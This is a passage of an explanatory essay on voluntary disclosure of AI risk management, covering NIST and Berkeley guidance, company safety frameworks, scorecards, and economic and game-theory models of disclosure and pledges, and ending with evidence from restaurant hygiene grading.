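# Voluntary disclosure of AI risk management and pressure from the public and markets

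## How public and market pressure is supposed to work without a law

Voluntary disclosure means that a company publishes information about its AI risks or safety practices without a law requiring it to. Much AI policy since 2023 depends on it. Governments and universities publish risk management guidance, which recommends ways to find, measure and reduce risks, and ask developers to follow it and report how they do so. In most places a developer that declines pays no fine. Only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of a report by an international group of experts.

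Why would a company do costly work that nobody can make it do? The usual answer is that other people will make it worth the company's while. Spelled out, that answer is a chain of five steps:

1. Somebody publishes guidance on what careful development looks like.
2. A company reports what it does.
3. Outsiders, such as researchers, journalists or auditors, assess the report.
4. Some audience acts on the assessment: customers, investors, insurers, or the wider public.
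5. The company changes its practice.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that if developers report safety information, outside experts can check the companies' claims about their models. This added scrutiny would give less cautious developers a reason to invest more in safety and adopt the best practices of others. But scrutiny gives a company that reason only if someone who reads the results can withhold something the company wants. Under the proposed scheme, the reports go to governments, other developers and selected independent experts, but not to customers or investors, who are central to most versions of the argument.

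Later steps can also affect earlier ones. A company that expects no customer to read its safety report has little reason to make it candid or detailed.

### What the guidance asks for

The best-known guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It released NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, for voluntary use, after workshops and several public drafts. The framework sorts the work into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* sets out in detail:

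- **Govern** covers the organisation itself: its policies, its culture, and who answers for which decision.
- **Map** means establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** means testing the system, before release and regularly afterwards, and tracking the risks that testing finds.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first and how, including whether the project should go ahead at all.

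Each function divides into categories and then subcategories. One subcategory under "govern" is that teams document the risks of what they build and communicate about its impacts more broadly. Another, under "map", is that the organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. NIST does not set that amount. It says that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select among the categories according to their resources.

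That flexibility makes sense for guidance that has to serve a hospital as well as a chatbot company, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has followed the guidance. A company that has adopted six subcategories out of several dozen can truthfully report that it uses the NIST framework.

The guidance that companies report against can also change. NIST is revising the framework, and according to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies, the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If those references are removed, a company that had reported on its misinformation risks because the guidance mentioned them would lose that reason to continue.

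More specific guidance exists for the largest models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), written at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the general framework to models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots. It sets out nine practices as the minimum for any developer that uses the profile. One is to set risk-tolerance thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. Here the profile cites NIST's advice that where catastrophic risks are present, development should stop until the developer can manage them. Another is to use red teams, people who attack a model on purpose, to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. A third is to check or update all of these steps whenever the developer makes a go/no-go choice about a major stage of development or deployment. Berkeley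 researchers added a companion profile for AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

An outsider can grade a company on these more easily than on the parent framework, because questions such as whether a red team tested the model before release have a yes-or-no answer. The thresholds are harder to grade because the company still chooses them, and a company that chooses lenient ones can comply without ever having to stop.

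Barrett and colleagues describe the profile, the most detailed guidance of this type, as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have incentives to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. They see voluntary uptake as a first stage that is not enough on its own. An earlier article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023), called for governments to make such standards mandatory and to give regulators the authority to enforce them. In it, they pointed to the leadership upheaval at OpenAI that November as a sign that commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' goodwill.

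### What companies publish

Developers do most of their reporting in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers publish a system card with a model to report the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Critics can compare what a developer promised in its framework with what it later reports in the card. For example, if a company's framework promises a test of whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon, the card for the next model should contain the result.

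Safety frameworks spread quickly. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and to reduce the risks they found. Three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that at least twelve companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

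Reporting can fail in at least three ways. The simplest is that a company publishes nothing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six organisations, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had still published no framework by late 2025. A company may also report selectively because of disclosure costs, which are whatever it loses by publishing, including what rivals learn. Economists have formal models of when a company facing such costs will disclose. Some omissions are defensible. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers document their choices in public system cards, but accept that they may leave out details of security vulnerabilities.

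The remaining problem is that a company can change its own commitments. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.0 in February 2026, and reached 3.4 later that year. Revision does not prove bad faith, because methods for testing models change fast, and a later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the elements that such policies share. But anyone who wants to hold a company to its commitments has to establish which version was in force when it released a given model.

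### What an outsider can see

Assessment usually takes the form of a scorecard, which grades several companies on the same criteria. Some scorecards are very thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assesses twelve companies on 65 criteria each. Assessment is difficult because most assessors have only the information that the companies chose to publish.

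Barrett and colleagues tested the Berkeley guidance on four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They rated each practice high, medium or low, but had to add a fourth grade, "Unclear", for cases where there was too little public information to judge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule to score sixteen companies on pledges they had made to the US government. A company scored one on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. A company could therefore score zero because it had done nothing or because it had done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies which made public pledges and say they favour transparency can fairly be judged on what they disclose.

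The defence is reasonable, but it means a company can raise its score by publishing a description of something it was already doing. An independent auditor with access to the company's systems could tell whether its practices had improved or only its disclosure, but without a law the auditor gets that access only if the company agrees.

### The market argument and the reply to it

An accurate assessment has an effect only if somebody cares enough to act on it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the fullest case that market participants will. It describes four mechanisms, which are insurance, auditing, procurement (the standards a large buyer sets for its suppliers) and due diligence (the checks investors make before they put money in). All four need comparable information, so the paper proposes that developers disclose the same things in the same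 form, such as quarterly spending on computing power, split between training and safety work, and the scale and outcomes of adversarial tests. Buyers, insurers and investors could then put a price on risk. Careful developers would get cheaper insurance, easier access to capital and more contracts, and rivals would copy them.

The paper expresses the investor's side of this in a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

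$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

An investor values a developer at $E(X) - \lambda\sigma(X)$, where $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ is the spread of possible returns, and $\lambda$ is how much the investor dislikes that spread. If two developers both have an expected return of 10, but one has a spread of 4 and the other a spread of 8, an investor whose $\lambda$ is 0.5 values them at 8 and 6. The riskier developer is worth 2 less to this investor, and that difference is the market pressure.

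Disclosure affects $\lambda$, which measures an investor's caution. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suppose that poor information may distort that caution in either direction. With their illustrative values and one unit of missing information, an investor enthusiastic about AI behaves as if $\lambda$ were about 0.3, and a nervous one as if it were about 0.8. The enthusiastic investor then applies a penalty of about 1.2 to the riskier developer, and the nervous one about 3.3. With full disclosure, both apply a penalty of 2. Disclosure therefore increases the pressure on risky companies during a boom and reduces it when investors are nervous. The equations do not include the more obvious benefit, that disclosure lets investors see which developer has the larger spread.

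A bigger gap is that $E(X)$ is a private return, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues note, so it leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately includes it. A corporate customer has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its data, but much less reason to avoid one that might help a stranger attack a power grid, unless a court would make someone in the supply chain pay. Insurers could give companies a financial reason to reduce such harm. When premiums rose in disaster-prone areas, the paper reports, owners of commercial property put on new roofs. But insurers price the claims they expect to pay, and the paper lists uncertain liability law as an obstacle, along with the opacity of AI systems and the number of businesses that depend on the same few models. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

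Sceptics argue that a pledge can be worse than none, because it satisfies the people whose dissatisfaction would have pushed the company to change. Wang and colleagues observe that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often no monitoring, and that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company that has changed nothing. Publishing a policy or joining a pledge without changing practice is called symbolic adoption.

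Critics who accept voluntary schemes in principle tend to want ways to check and enforce them. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called for interim reports, independent audits, monitoring, and consequences that companies and civil society would define together. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* similarly distinguishes letting someone look at a model from answering to an independent body. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

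Supporters of the market argument share some of the sceptics' concerns. Moreira Tomei and colleagues themselves warn of "safety washing", comparing it to the greenwashing that inconsistent measures allowed in sustainable investment. The two sides disagree about whether audiences can tell real changes from symbolic ones, and whether they would pay for the difference. If they cannot tell, a company under pressure will choose the cheapest response that quiets its critics, and publishing a new document nearly always costs less than delaying a product.

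### Disclosure, practice and harm

Claims that pressure "worked" often conflate three outcomes: more disclosure, better practice and less harm. A developer that scores badly for saying nothing about red-teaming might publish a long account of its red-teaming the following year. This increases disclosure, but practice has not changed if the company had been running the same tests all along. If it hired a red team because of the score, practice has improved, but harm falls only if the team finds problems that matter and the company fixes them. The team may miss such problems because, as CADE notes, tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use. Practice can also improve without more disclosure, since a company may tighten the security around its models and, for security reasons, tell nobody.

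Disclosure is much the easiest of the three to count, so most of the numbers about AI companies concern it.

Even when a company does change its practices, the cause may be unclear. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite BP's conduct after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a case of investor pressure. In their account, BP lost 55% of its market value, investors demanded fuller disclosure of its liabilities, and the company came to allocate $5 billion a year to a shift toward renewable energy. They also report that BP bore $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements. Those costs, which came partly from legal action, could also explain the shift. Moreover, spending on renewables does not make drilling rigs safer. To credit the investors, one would want to compare BP with similar oil companies whose investors did not press them. If those companies also moved money into renewables, investor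 pressure would explain little of BP's shift.

Wang and colleagues raise the same point about AI pledges when they ask for reports that would show whether the pledge caused companies to act differently. Comparison groups are scarce because there are few leading developers, and they face the same journalists and draft laws at the same time.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different steps. Economic models show when a company should be expected to disclose, and studies of other industries can supply the comparison groups that AI lacks. The evidence on AI itself includes product tests that researchers repeated after naming the companies, scorecards from successive years, checks of pledges against published conduct, and histories of companies that reversed a decision under criticism. The behaviour of customers, investors and insurers shows whether disclosures have an audience. The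 dates on which laws passed, or looked likely to pass, help to show how much of any change was due to pressure rather than law.

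## What economic models predict about voluntary disclosure

A seller often knows something about a product that buyers cannot see. Economists have long asked whether sellers will reveal such information when no law requires it. In the best-known answer, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 articles that, under certain conditions, every seller reveals what it knows because buyers take silence as bad news. Economists call this process unravelling.

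### How silence unravels

In a simple model, many developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. Customers pay a developer an amount equal to its score if they know it, and otherwise pay the average score of all the developers that keep quiet.

Suppose that at first nobody discloses. The average is 50, so customers pay everyone 50. A developer with a score of 80 loses 30 by keeping quiet, and every other developer above 50 also has a reason to publish. Once they have all published, the silent developers range from 0 to 50 and average 25. Now everyone above 25 gains by publishing, which brings the average down to 12.5, and so on. To find where this stops, let $t$ be the score at which a developer does equally well either way. Publishing earns it $t$. Silence earns it the average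 of the scores from 0 to $t$, which is $t/2$. So

$$t = \frac{t}{2},$$

which holds only when $t = 0$. Every developer with a score above zero discloses.

A vague announcement does not help a developer either. A developer could truthfully announce that its score is at least 40, but customers who reason this way will pay only what they would for a score of 40, because a developer with a score of 60 would have announced 60. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a later survey of persuasion and disclosure in markets, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost, leaving a wary customer to wonder about the charts he did not show.

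The argument takes each developer's safety as given, so strictly it predicts only disclosure. But it also implies that disclosure gives developers a financial reason to become safer, which is the basic market argument for voluntary disclosure. If customers know every score, a developer that raises its score from 30 to 40 earns 10 more, so it will make the improvement whenever the work costs less than 10.

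This prediction holds only if customers care about safety and know that the developer has something to reveal, publishing is free, and the developer can prove its claims. Much of what AI companies publish is closer to assertion than to proof. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) observes that a company can send a cheap signal of good conduct without changing much about its behaviour, while an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success. If a developer with a score of 10 can publish the same statement of principles as one with a score of 90, customers learn nothing from the statement or its absence.

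### When publishing costs something

Now suppose that publishing costs 10, perhaps because rivals learn from the report. The developer that does equally well either way has a score of $t$ such that

$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 20.$$

Developers that score below 20 stay silent. Their scores average 10, so customers pay each of them 10. A developer with a score of 15 knows that customers undervalue it, but it would earn only 5 after the cost of publishing. Robert Verrecchia worked out a model of this kind in 1983.

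In this example, the silent range is twice the cost. With a cost of 25, half of all developers stay silent, and with a cost of 50, nobody publishes. Customers' lack of interest has the same effect as a high cost. If customers pay only 0.5 for each point of safety, everyone below 40 stays silent at a cost of 10. If they pay 0.2, everyone does. A company's silence may therefore mean that it has something to hide or that too few customers were interested to cover the cost of publishing.

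The effect on practice is worse than the effect on disclosure. A developer that improves from 5 to 15 stays in the silent group, and customers pay it 10 both before and after. It gains only if it gets past 20, so the developers with the weakest practices have the least reason to make small improvements.

### When a developer may have nothing to report

Silence is also less damning if customers cannot tell whether a developer has any results. Ronald Dye published the standard model of this situation in 1985. Suppose that half of the developers have run no safety tests, that nobody can prove having run none, and that publishing is free again. The silent group now contains two sorts of developer: those without results, whose scores average 50, and those with results below some threshold $t$, who average $t/2$. A developer at the threshold earns the same by publishing as by hiding among them:

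$$t = \frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times \frac{t}{100} \times \frac{t}{2}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{t}{100}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the silent developers' scores, and the denominator is the number of silent developers. This simplifies to $t^2 + 200t - 10{,}000 = 0$, so $t$ is about 41.

So an informed developer stays silent if its score is below about 41, and customers pay it 41 however low the score is. This works because about 71% of silent developers really have no results, and customers cannot pay less to those hiding results without also paying less to the rest.

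If only a tenth of developers had no results, the threshold would fall to 24. Anything that makes testing normal, including guidance such as the NIST framework, could therefore increase disclosure without any increase in public pressure, because a lack of results would become a less plausible reason for silence. In the model, an untested developer also benefits from running tests, as long as it can hide the results. If it tests in secret, publishes a score above 41 and conceals lower scores, its expected earnings rise from 41 to about 59. Developers might therefore test more than they appear to and publish only favorable results. That incentive disappears if tests are expensive enough, or if customers find out that a developer has run tests and start to ask for the results.

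Outsiders may not be able to tell which of the two obstacles is preventing disclosure. Either could explain a grade of "Unclear" from Barrett and colleagues or a zero from Wang and colleagues. Protecting trade secrets would help with one obstacle, while more testing would help with the other.

### Whether people read silence as bad news

Even the model with a disclosure cost assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess. The theory predicts that senders will report every number above 1, and that receivers who hear nothing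 will guess 1.

Senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, and the senders who withheld numbers had generally judged correctly that some receivers would give them the benefit of the doubt.

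Even a small share of naive customers lets some developers gain by staying silent. In the earlier example, scores range from 0 to 100, disclosure is free, and developers with scores below a threshold $t$ stay silent. If half of the customers naively value a silent developer at 50 and the other half correctly value it at $t/2$, a silent developer earns the average of the two. Setting this average equal to $t$ gives a threshold of about 33, so a third of developers stay silent. If only a fifth of customers are naive, the threshold is still about 17.

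Jin and colleagues found the excess trust when participants did not get repeated feedback. This matters for AI because customers get much more feedback on some problems than on others. A business that buys a chatbot will soon find out if the chatbot invents refund policies, but it will probably never learn whether the developer withheld an alarming result about biological weapons. If the rare disaster does happen, the business will learn too late for the knowledge to help. The experiment had no brands, journalists or analysts, any of which could make an audience more or less sceptical, so its results need to be checked against field studies of disclosure in other industries.

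### Journalists as a substitute for regulators

In the models described so far, customers draw conclusions on their own. Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups of researchers, add journalists and other commentators who investigate developers and advise the public. Both papers use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that have been earning more than average instead of calculating the best one. The researchers then track which strategies spread.

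*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models two groups that learn in this way, developers and users. A developer earns $b_c$ each time a user adopts its product, and pays an extra $c_c$ to make the product safe. A user gains from a safe product and loses more than that from an unsafe one. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow the media. Reliable media judge a developer correctly with probability $q$ and charge the user $c_i$ to cover the cost of investigation. Unreliable media are free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

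Consider a developer whose customers all follow reliable media. If it builds safely, they adopt with probability $q$, and it earns $qb_c - c_c$. If it cuts corners, the media wrongly clear it with probability $1-q$, and it earns $(1-q)b_c$. Safety pays when

$$(2q - 1)\,b_c > c_c.$$

In one of the paper's runs, $b_c$ is 0.4, $c_c$ is 0.2 and the media are right 90% of the time. The left side is then 0.32, so safety is comfortably profitable. If the media were right 70% of the time, the left side would be 0.16 and safety would lose money.

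Not everyone follows reliable media. Users who always adopt, never adopt or choose at random treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so they give developers no incentive to be safe. If a share $m$ of users follow reliable media, the condition becomes $m(2q-1)b_c > c_c$. With the same numbers, $m$ must exceed 62.5%. A scorecard that specialists admire but few buyers read would fall far short of that threshold.

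Users also won't keep paying for good information indefinitely. With this run's other values (a gain of 0.4 from a safe product, a loss of 0.8 from an unsafe one and a news cost of 0.05), reliable media are worth paying for only while between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Above that range, users do better to adopt everything without checking, and below it they do better to adopt nothing. This produces a cycle in which scrutiny makes developers safe, users stop buying information, developers start to cut corners, and scrutiny becomes worth paying for again.

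The system does not always recover, and whether it does can depend on how many developers are safe at the start. The cycle continued when half of them began as safe, but when only 45% did, the system collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixtures with somewhat different costs, and 38.6% of them ended in that collapse. The system could escape it in simulations of small populations whose members occasionally switch strategy at random, though this is reassuring only if real companies experiment as freely as the simulated ones.

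Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, give the commentators interests of their own and add regulators as a fourth group. A commentator who investigates pays $c_I$ and always gets the answer right. One who does not bother is wrong with probability $p_w$. A correct recommendation earns a reputational benefit $b_I$, and a wrong one brings a reputational loss $c_w$. Honest work pays the commentator when

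$$c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w).$$

Suppose that a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, and that $b_I$ and $c_w$ are both 1. Commentators then investigate only if the cost of investigating is less than 1, so they investigate at a cost of 0.5 and guess at a cost of 5.

If the condition holds and a developer's revenue from adoption exceeds the cost of safety, there is a stable outcome in which commentators investigate, users follow their advice and developers build safely. Regulators do nothing in this outcome because the commentators have made regulation an unnecessary expense. But when unsafe products harm users, there is also a stable outcome in which commentators don't investigate, users don't adopt and developers don't build safely. In a variant where the commentators investigate the regulators instead of the developers, effective regulation becomes necessary again. Balabanova and colleagues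 also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. As commentators, the language models investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. Since the prompts listed every payoff, this is better evidence about how language models respond to stated payoffs than about how newspapers behave.

Neither paper models disclosure by developers. In these models, disclosure would matter through its effect on the cost and accuracy of journalists' reporting. A detailed system card makes an investigation cheaper, and a selective one makes it less accurate, so companies have some control over the scrutiny that is supposed to discipline them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the immediate user, so their model gives no reason to expect that good journalism would protect other people through the market.

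### Warnings that rivals also read

All of these models treat disclosure cost as a fixed sum. In a technology race, that cost depends on what rivals infer from the disclosure, and they may reason as carefully as customers do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. It also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

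Ding opens with the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders, but it also revealed that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities. Ding does not claim that the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule, and public records cannot establish whether it did.

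In the model, a laboratory with evidence of a hazard is either advanced or not, and its rival cannot see which. After a warning from the laboratory, the rival either keeps to its schedule or brings forward its next research investment. Catching up is worth more to the rival if the laboratory is advanced.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Share of laboratories with hazard evidence that are advanced | 0.6 |
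| $u$ | How likely the rival must think it that the laboratory is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.4 |
| $K_H$ | What an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| $K_L$ | What any other laboratory loses | 1 |
| $b$ | What a laboratory gains by warning, before costs | 1.4 |
| $C$ | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning; costs range evenly from 0 to $C$ | 4 |
| $x$ | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | To be found |

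A laboratory warns if the gain exceeds its preparation cost plus the expected loss from acceleration. The share of advanced laboratories that warn is therefore $(b - K_Hx)/C$, and the share of other laboratories that warn is $(b - K_Lx)/C$.

Suppose that the rival never accelerated. Both kinds of laboratory would warn 35% of the time, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above the rival's threshold of 40%, so it would want to accelerate. Now suppose that it always accelerated. Advanced laboratories would lose 2 to gain 1.4, so none of them would warn. Every warning would come from a laboratory that was not advanced, and there would be no point in chasing it. The rival must therefore do something in between. Ding shows that it accelerates with probability $x = b/b^\dagger$, where

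$$b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H - K_L)}{q-u} = 2 + \frac{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 1}{0.2} = 2.8.$$

So $x = 1.4/2.8 = 0.5$, meaning the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. When they have evidence of a hazard, advanced laboratories warn 10% of the time and others 22.5%. Advanced laboratories therefore issue 40% of the warnings, although they hold 60% of the hazard evidence. That share makes the rival indifferent between accelerating and waiting.

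This is nearly the reverse of unravelling, in which the developers with the most impressive information publish first. The laboratories with the most advanced systems are the most reluctant to give warnings, even though the public might most want to hear theirs. The result depends on the lead being small enough for a rival to contest. If the rival had no hope of catching up, news of progress would discourage it, and advanced laboratories would have less reason to keep quiet.

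Rewarding candour can also speed up the race between laboratories. Suppose that a subsidy raises $b$ by a fifth, from 1.4 to 1.68. Both kinds of laboratory issue a fifth more warnings, but the rival now accelerates after 60% of them, and the total number of accelerations rises by 44%. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40%. Someone who judged the subsidy only by the number and quality of warnings would call it a success and miss the faster race.

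Whether voluntary warnings make accidents more likely depends on why the laboratory issues them. If it warns only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, Ding proves that the warnings reduce the risk of that accident, even though some of them provoke a rival to accelerate. This is because a laboratory that bears part of the damage will not issue a warning that does more harm than good. Outside rewards can lead it to issue such warnings anyway. In Ding's main numerical example, a warning cuts the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration adds 4, so warnings raise the risk if the rival accelerates after more than three quarters of them. With no subsidy, voluntary warnings lower the overall accident probability by about 0.020 percentage points. A subsidy of 1.725 nearly doubles that reduction, to 0.039 points. At a subsidy of 3.25 the reduction falls to 0.024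 points, and at 6.25 the warnings raise the probability by 0.077 points. A positive subsidy is the safest choice only when the laboratory's own stake in avoiding the accident is small enough.

Ding counts publicity among the outside rewards, so praise and new customers act in the model just as a cash subsidy does. This makes the result a problem for anyone who wants the public and the markets to reward openness. A private channel to defenders does better. Adding one to the case with a subsidy of 3.25 cuts the rival's response from 61% of public warnings to 8%, and accident risk falls more than six times as far as with the subsidy alone. The benefit comes from keeping the rival out of the channel, so Kolt and colleagues' reporting scheme would not provide it, because other developers also receive the reports.

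### Pledges that companies can decline but not break

Besides disclosing information, companies can voluntarily promise to behave safely. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models when such promises work in a race between developers. Each developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is $s$ times as fast. The winner takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner has probability $p_r$ of losing everything in a disaster.

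The risk of disaster determines whether each developer's interest conflicts with the group's. At $s = 1.5$, the value in most of the paper's results, developers choose safety without encouragement if the risk is above about 78%. If it is below about 33%, they rush, and the group is better off for it. Between those levels, they would all do better if everyone worked safely, but each is tempted to rush.

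A regulator who punished all unsafe work would help when the risk is in the middle range. When the risk is low, this would suppress innovation that is beneficial in the model, and nobody knows early in a technology's development which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore let two developers choose whether to agree to work safely. The penalty for breaking the agreement slows a developer down, but a developer that never agreed can take risks without punishment.

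In the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to commit, work safely with partners who also commit, punish any who cheat, and race unsafely against everyone else. A developer that refuses to commit gains no advantage over an opponent using this strategy, while two that commit both do better. When the risk is low, developers that openly take risks win instead. The agreements therefore lead to the best outcome in the model without anyone having to measure the risk beforehand.

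That result depends on the assumption that a disaster makes the risk-taker lose its prize but does not harm bystanders. A 30% chance of disaster can count as socially acceptable only under that assumption, and the low-risk range would shrink if the model included other people's losses.

The agreements are also voluntary only in that developers are free to join. Once they have joined, a partner or an institution can detect and punish violations. Most AI pledges have no such mechanism, a point Wang and colleagues made about voluntary measures generally. When Han and colleagues made punishment inefficient, so that it hurt the punisher as much as the violator, developers that committed and then worked unsafely began to appear, which is a form of symbolic adoption. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's public reputation might serve as the penalty, but this would depend on somebody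 noticing the violation.

### What data could check

These models are not evidence about what AI companies do, but their predictions differ, and data could show which are right. If unravelling happens even partly, companies that stay silent on an indicator should turn out to have worse practices than those that report, once a leak or a new law reveals what they do. Disclosure-cost models predict that gaps will cluster on indicators that help rivals, such as details of training, and that companies will quickly report items that don't, such as a whistleblowing policy. If companies stay silent mainly because they lack test results, disclosure should rise as testing becomes routine, even where customers and journalists are no more attentive than before.

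Customers and investors who treat silence as bad news should think less of a company that releases a model without a system card. If they don't react, the company learns that it loses little by staying silent. Refusing to answer surveys from groups that grade companies is also informative, because the companies that expect poor grades gain the most by not answering. Some companies have stopped responding to these surveys.

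The media models predict that safety practices will improve when buyers bear the harm and can switch to another product, but will change little when the harm falls on people who didn't buy it. They also predict that improvements made under scrutiny will fade once users begin to take safety for granted. A single before-and-after comparison would miss this decline.

Ding's model is harder to test. A researcher would have to compare a rival's actions after a warning with the computing and release plans it had already made, and to distinguish faster capability research from purely defensive steps such as giving security teams early access. Ding also proposes comparing public warnings with confidential logs of every evaluation, held by an oversight body, to show which findings the laboratories withheld. The model also predicts different effects from voluntary and compulsory reports. In the worked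 example, the rival accelerates after half of voluntary warnings but would accelerate after every report required by law, because compulsory reports would include the advanced laboratories that now stay silent.

Economic models predict that companies will keep the pledges whose breach outsiders can detect and punish, and break more of the others. A pledge should have little effect on practice if every company signs it and none can be caught breaking it.

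## What disclosure and ratings did in other industries

Unlike AI, the restaurant, chemical and hospital industries have hundreds or thousands of similar organisations, only some of which came under pressure at any given time. Most of the careful studies are about disclosure required by law. Such a law has a starting date and covers only some firms, so researchers can compare those firms with the rest. The results can show whether an audience reacts to information and whether firms then improve, but they are weaker evidence on whether firms would have published anything without the law.

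### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection on a card in the window. Restaurants were already being inspected, but diners could not see the results at the door. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998. The county's 88 incorporated cities could choose whether to adopt it. In cities that had not yet done so, inspectors still issued the card but restaurants decided whether to display it, so disclosure was compulsory in some parts of the county and voluntary in others.

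Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection records to sales tax data and found that diners responded to restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%, but some of the increase came from lenient grading. Many restaurants now scored exactly 90, the lowest mark that earned an A, whereas scores had not clustered there before. Jin and Leslie think that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

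Hospital records were a better test of whether kitchens had become cleaner, because they did not depend on how leniently inspectors graded restaurants. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by 20% where display was compulsory and by 13% where it was voluntary.

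The 13% may not be due to voluntary disclosure alone. Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory, as it did in most of the cities within a year. Diners also do not seem to have read a missing card as bad news. Under voluntary display, the effects on revenue of an A, a B, a C and no card were statistically indistinguishable. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a later voluntary scheme, found that the better A restaurants tended not to post their grades, while weaker As and better Bs did. This contradicts the unravelling that theory predicts, and a diner who avoided restaurants with no posted grade would have missed some of the cleanest kitchens.

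### Why researchers dispute the hospital figures

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grading since Jin and Leslie published their results. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the reported drop in illness was cited in 61% of the policy debates it identified. The three researchers had believed in the drop themselves, but while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they realised that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They then used hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports from 1964 to 2015 to examine why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

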